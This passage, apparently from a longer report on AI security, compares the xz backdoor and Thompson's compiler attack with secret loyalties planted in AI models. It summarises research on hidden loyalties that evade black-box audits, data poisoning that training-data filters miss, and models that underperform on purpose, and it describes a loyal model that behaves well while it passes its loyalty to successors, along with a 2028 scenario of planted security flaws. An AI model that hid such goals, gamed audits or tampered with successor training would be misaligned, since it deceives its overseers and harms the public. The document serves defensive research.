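Using an AI model to build the next one is similar to compiling a compiler with itself. Banerjee argues that once models can train their successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on indefinitely without further help from the attacker. Its best strategy would be to behave well for a long time and let the loyalty spread. Until models can do this, an attacker would have to start again with each new model and risk discovery every time, as Jia Tan did with each release. Banerjee therefore expects attackers to wait until models can train their successors.

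A loyalty that depends on a password could spread too, but a person would have to start the spread. In Forethought's scenario, an insider puts the password where many copies of the model will read it, such as in the company's code. The copies that see it pass it on to others, and together they tamper with the next model.

Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor perfectly, but it relied on finding particular lines of text in the source and would have stopped working if another programmer had happened to rewrite them. A loyal model could adapt to a new training process, but it could not guarantee an exact copy of its loyalty. The successor might learn a distorted version, or later training might remove it. A loyalty planted nine months into a year-long training run would have to survive the last three months. The model would also have to interfere with the training process itself, and Kwon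 notes that a company can concentrate its monitoring there.

Cox explains how programmers can now defend against Thompson's attack. They compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, which produces a new compiler. Then they compile the same source again, once with the suspect compiler and once with the new one. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, the two results should match bit for bit. An attacker could evade this check only by compromising both original compilers in the same way.

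This works because compiling the same source in the same way should always give the same result. AI developers have no such test. If two different models each helped to train a successor, the successors' weights would differ even if both were honest, and a planted loyalty could go unnoticed among those differences.

The developers of the Go language avoid the problem in another way. They never require a compiler to compile itself, and anyone can rebuild the current one through a chain of earlier versions that starts with one written in C. An AI company could do something similar by keeping its old models out of the training of new ones, but it would lose much of the speed it hopes to gain from automated research.

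| | xz backdoor | Password-triggered model | Open-ended loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A command signed with one private key | A password in the model's input | Nothing fixed; the model judges when to act |
| **Action** | Runs the command it receives | Follows any instruction and works out the steps | Whatever the model thinks will help the principal |
| **Source of intent** | The attacker, at the time of use | Anyone with the password, at the time of use | The planter, in advance; the model then applies it to each case |
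| **Spread** | Only when people package and install it | None by itself, but an insider could use it to plant a loyalty in later models | The model can pass it on once it helps to train its successors |

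## Whether a hidden loyalty would be found as the xz backdoor was

Andres Freund found the xz backdoor because he noticed that logins took half a second too long and was curious enough to find out why. The software was public, so he could trace the delay to particular files without asking anyone's permission. Finding a secret loyalty in an AI model would require similar luck, since it would also depend on a symptom, someone who notices it, and a way to confirm the suspicion.

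### A symptom to notice

The xz backdoor slowed sshd because it made the program do extra work. A hidden loyalty changes the values of a model's weights but not their number, so the model does the same amount of arithmetic for each word. Any symptom would therefore have to appear in what the model writes or does.

Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions was a symptom of this kind. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites what appears to be this incident. As in Freund's discovery, ordinary users with no special access noticed something odd. But xAI called the behaviour unintended, so presumably nobody had tried to hide it, and a web search is easy to see. If the model had repeated Musk's opinions without looking them up, users would have had to compare many answers to notice.

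*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested what happens when someone tries to hide a loyalty. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger built model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it and test ways to detect it. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage extremists whose actions would help one politician. In some of the 60,237 training conversations the model encouraged the user, and in others it refused because the user was not an extremist or supported a different politician.

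All three models learned to encourage the intended users in about 70% of test conversations. They wrongly did so in at most one in 40 conversations with non-extremists and one in 100 conversations about other politicians. Their word predictions on everyday requests were almost identical to those of the original models.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals also encouraged extremists in 19% of conversations about other politicians, and in 39% of those where the user wanted to act against the favoured one. Omitting the refusals would therefore produce symptoms that a careful attacker could mostly avoid.

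### Questioning the model

A black-box audit examines only a model's inputs and outputs, not its weights or training data. Lamerton and Roger ran these audits at five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they used five techniques, such as asking the model directly whom it served, or writing the start of a confession for it to complete. They collected 30 responses per technique and checked every apparent success by hand, because models often invent hidden aims when questioned. The table gives the share of 150 responses that revealed the loyalty.

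| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, and who the principal is | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the principal and what activates the loyalty | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

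The original models scored zero at every level, so even five revealing responses in 150 might be enough to arouse suspicion. But Lamerton and Roger could tell which responses really revealed the loyalty because they had planted it themselves. About a third of the responses that their automated judge flagged were false positives. They also trained three models on mostly harmless data, and at the fourth level these revealed the loyalty in at most one response out of 150.

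They then used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. At the first four levels, its scores barely separated loyal models from clean ones. At the fifth, people who read the transcripts saw loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest loyal model and in 70% of conversations with the clean model of the same size, which had no loyalty but went along with extreme requests.

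Suppose an auditor holds one conversation with each of 100 loyal models and 100 clean ones that behave at these rates. About 40 loyal models and 70 clean ones will look loyal. If the auditor picks one of those 110 at random, the chance that it is really loyal is 40 in 110, or 36%. A loyal-looking transcript therefore lowers the chance that a model is loyal, which was 50% before the conversation.

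A suspicious transcript isn't good evidence of innocence either, because each rate comes from only 20 conversations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61% for the loyal model and from 48% to 85% for the clean one. Even if the rates were 61% for the loyal model and 48% for the clean one, the most favourable combination for detection, a suspicious transcript would raise the chance of loyalty only from 50% to 56%.

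A better test repeats the same audit with other politicians' names. The 7-billion-parameter model showed loyalty to its real principal in 18% of responses, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. But the auditors already knew what activated the loyalty.

Auditors have also struggled to detect other hidden behaviour. Zelenka-Martin, Makins and colleagues (2025) set up a game in which one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell these models from the others. Black-box methods failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker models.

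In January 2026 Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but might not as models got better at keeping secrets. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that the first part of this guess was too optimistic for narrow loyalties. A model that served its principal in many situations would give auditors more chances to catch it, though a capable one might also recognise an audit and behave normally during it.

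### Checking the training data

The same loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had a small Claude model rate how concerning 100 random conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. Finding one poisoned conversation might be enough for a company to start an investigation.

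A real training set would be a harder test. The monitor gave its worst rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, and at that rate a million harmless conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The poisoned examples were also common, and they openly showed an assistant encouraging political violence.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and found that 100 poisoned documents were too few. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, so a random sample of 100 training documents would almost certainly have contained none of them.

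However, these models learned only to produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared. A loyalty seems to need much more data. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a fixed phrase, but their narrow loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 conversations. This supports Joe Kwon's side of the dispute about how much data a loyalty needs, at least for one training method, and it means there would be more poisoned data for a monitor to find.

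But poisoned training data may not look suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model that favoured the United Kingdom write short answers to everyday requests, and removed any answer with a detectable reference to the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the United Kingdom. The method also worked for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and, less reliably, Stalin.

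Researchers tested 11 defences that work on training data. The main filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filtering model was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. These filters flagged clean data about as often. The same kinds of filter had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks.

GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers after training on the pro-Reagan data with a random tenth removed. The best-informed filter reduced this to 64%, and having another model reword every training answer reduced it to 60%. A classifier trained on real samples of the poisoned data stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

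However, the main datasets Draganov and colleagues used were entirely poisoned. The effect also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, which it did not in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An outsider who controls a tiny part of the training data would therefore find this attack much harder than an insider who supplies a whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

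Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer in German. The requests all came from a user called Michael, and no list contained any German. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

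Their explanation is that in the poisoned data, the name "Michael" and the task of listing numbers always occur together, so the model connects German with the task. The clean lists show that the task doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the hidden trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

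n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. At the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%.

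The xz test files were similarly harmless without the altered build file, which was not in the public repository. A reviewer who tested the suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could wrongly clear it. But Clarke and colleagues experimented only with small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data.

### Confirming a suspicion

Popular AI models have many curious users, but most of them could not follow up a suspicion as Freund did. The strongest models are available only through their developers' services, so outsiders can question them but cannot inspect the weights. Developers could make a comparison like Freund's between a clean run and a compromised one. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activity before and after a stage of training.

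For models whose weights are public, Microsoft described a scanner in February 2026 that looks for three signs of a backdoor:

- The trigger dominates the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next word, and often makes the output much more predictable.
- The model can be made to repeat fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
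- Parts of the trigger, or garbled versions of it, often work too.

The last of these is an advantage over xz, where only a command signed with the attacker's private key had any effect. Defenders can use the scanner without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

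A loyalty with no password would be even harder to find. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that some standard methods look for the shortcut that a trigger creates in a model's decisions, and such a loyalty has no fixed trigger to reconstruct. Researchers could instead look for signs that the model gives one person's interests special weight. Forethought warns that these signs may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the person, and that a narrow loyalty might leave few traces.

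Some evidence about looking inside models is encouraging. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple tests of a model's internal activity detected "sleeper agents", and they suggest trying such methods on their own models. Simple internal tests also did better than black-box methods in the game run by Zelenka-Martin and colleagues, but they had their own weaknesses.

### Banerjee's case for the defenders

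Banerjee argued on 20 May 2026 that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which harmful aims emerge from training by accident. The xz case and the experiments bear on several of his five reasons.

Defenders can plant the same loyalty in a model of their own and study the signs it leaves. The attacker will probably also want a way to check that the loyalty took hold, and defenders might discover that method. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, about what is possible rather than likely. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that planting a loyalty can leave traces in logs, data and the history of code changes.

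The rehearsal works only if defenders are at least as capable as the attacker and have as much computing power. Davidson and colleagues had already doubted that outside auditors would be in that position. A company could refuse them access by citing safety, national security or intellectual property. If one company were far ahead, there might be no outsiders with the expertise to check its models.

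Defenders can monitor people instead of AI. Banerjee expects attackers to have an automated researcher plant the loyalty, which means telling it what to do in fairly plain language. Those instructions should be easier to check than the output of a superhuman model, but checking them would not catch a chief executive who had obtained unmonitored access.

Different companies' models are unlikely to share a hidden loyalty, so a government could have several of them check one another's work. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will get far ahead of the others, which would leave no equally capable model to check that company's model.

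**Catching a loyalty can stop the attacker from trying again.** A company can fire the person responsible and the authorities can prosecute, whereas accidental misalignment may return in the next training run. But in the xz case, Freund exposed the backdoor and nobody has identified Jia Tan, who could be working on another project under a new name. An AI company at least knows who its employees are, though Banerjee accepts that states are harder to shut out.

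**There are few plausible principals.** Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, plus another 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider with access to training is included, and suggests testing for loyalty to each. But in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, knowing the principal helped only a little unless auditors also knew what activated the loyalty. Testing 25 principals in 100 situations each, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 50,000 conversations. A large company could afford that, but it would still miss a loyalty that appeared only in a situation it hadn't tested.

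### Getting rid of it

After Freund exposed the xz backdoor, Linux distributions could go back to an earlier version. The project's public history showed when the malicious files had arrived, and the earlier version did nearly everything the new one did.

An AI company could also return to an earlier copy of a model, but it would need to know when the model acquired the loyalty. If the poisoned data came early in training, the last clean copy might be far less capable. With a record of where all the data came from, the company could drop everything from a compromised source and retrain, even if no filter could pick out the individual poisoned examples.

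Training the loyalty out would be cheaper but less certain. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour in Anthropic's research on sleeper agents. Training a model specifically against such behaviour can also teach it to hide the behaviour better. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Forethought proposes an experiment in which defenders plant several passwords of their own, train them all out, and see whether an unknown password disappears too. Even if that worked, a company that had struggled to detect the loyalty would find it hard to confirm that the loyalty was gone.

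Replacing the model may not be enough if it has already helped to build other things. Debian reinstalled its build machines in case the xz backdoor had compromised them. An AI company would have to check every successor the model had helped to train, the data it had written or filtered, and the monitors it had worked on. The company would need people, or a model it still trusted, to do this.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model in 2028 that secretly inserts security flaws into American software. Its developer discovers this after nine months, by which time the model has written nearly all new code. Since nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, companies and the government have to rewrite years of work.
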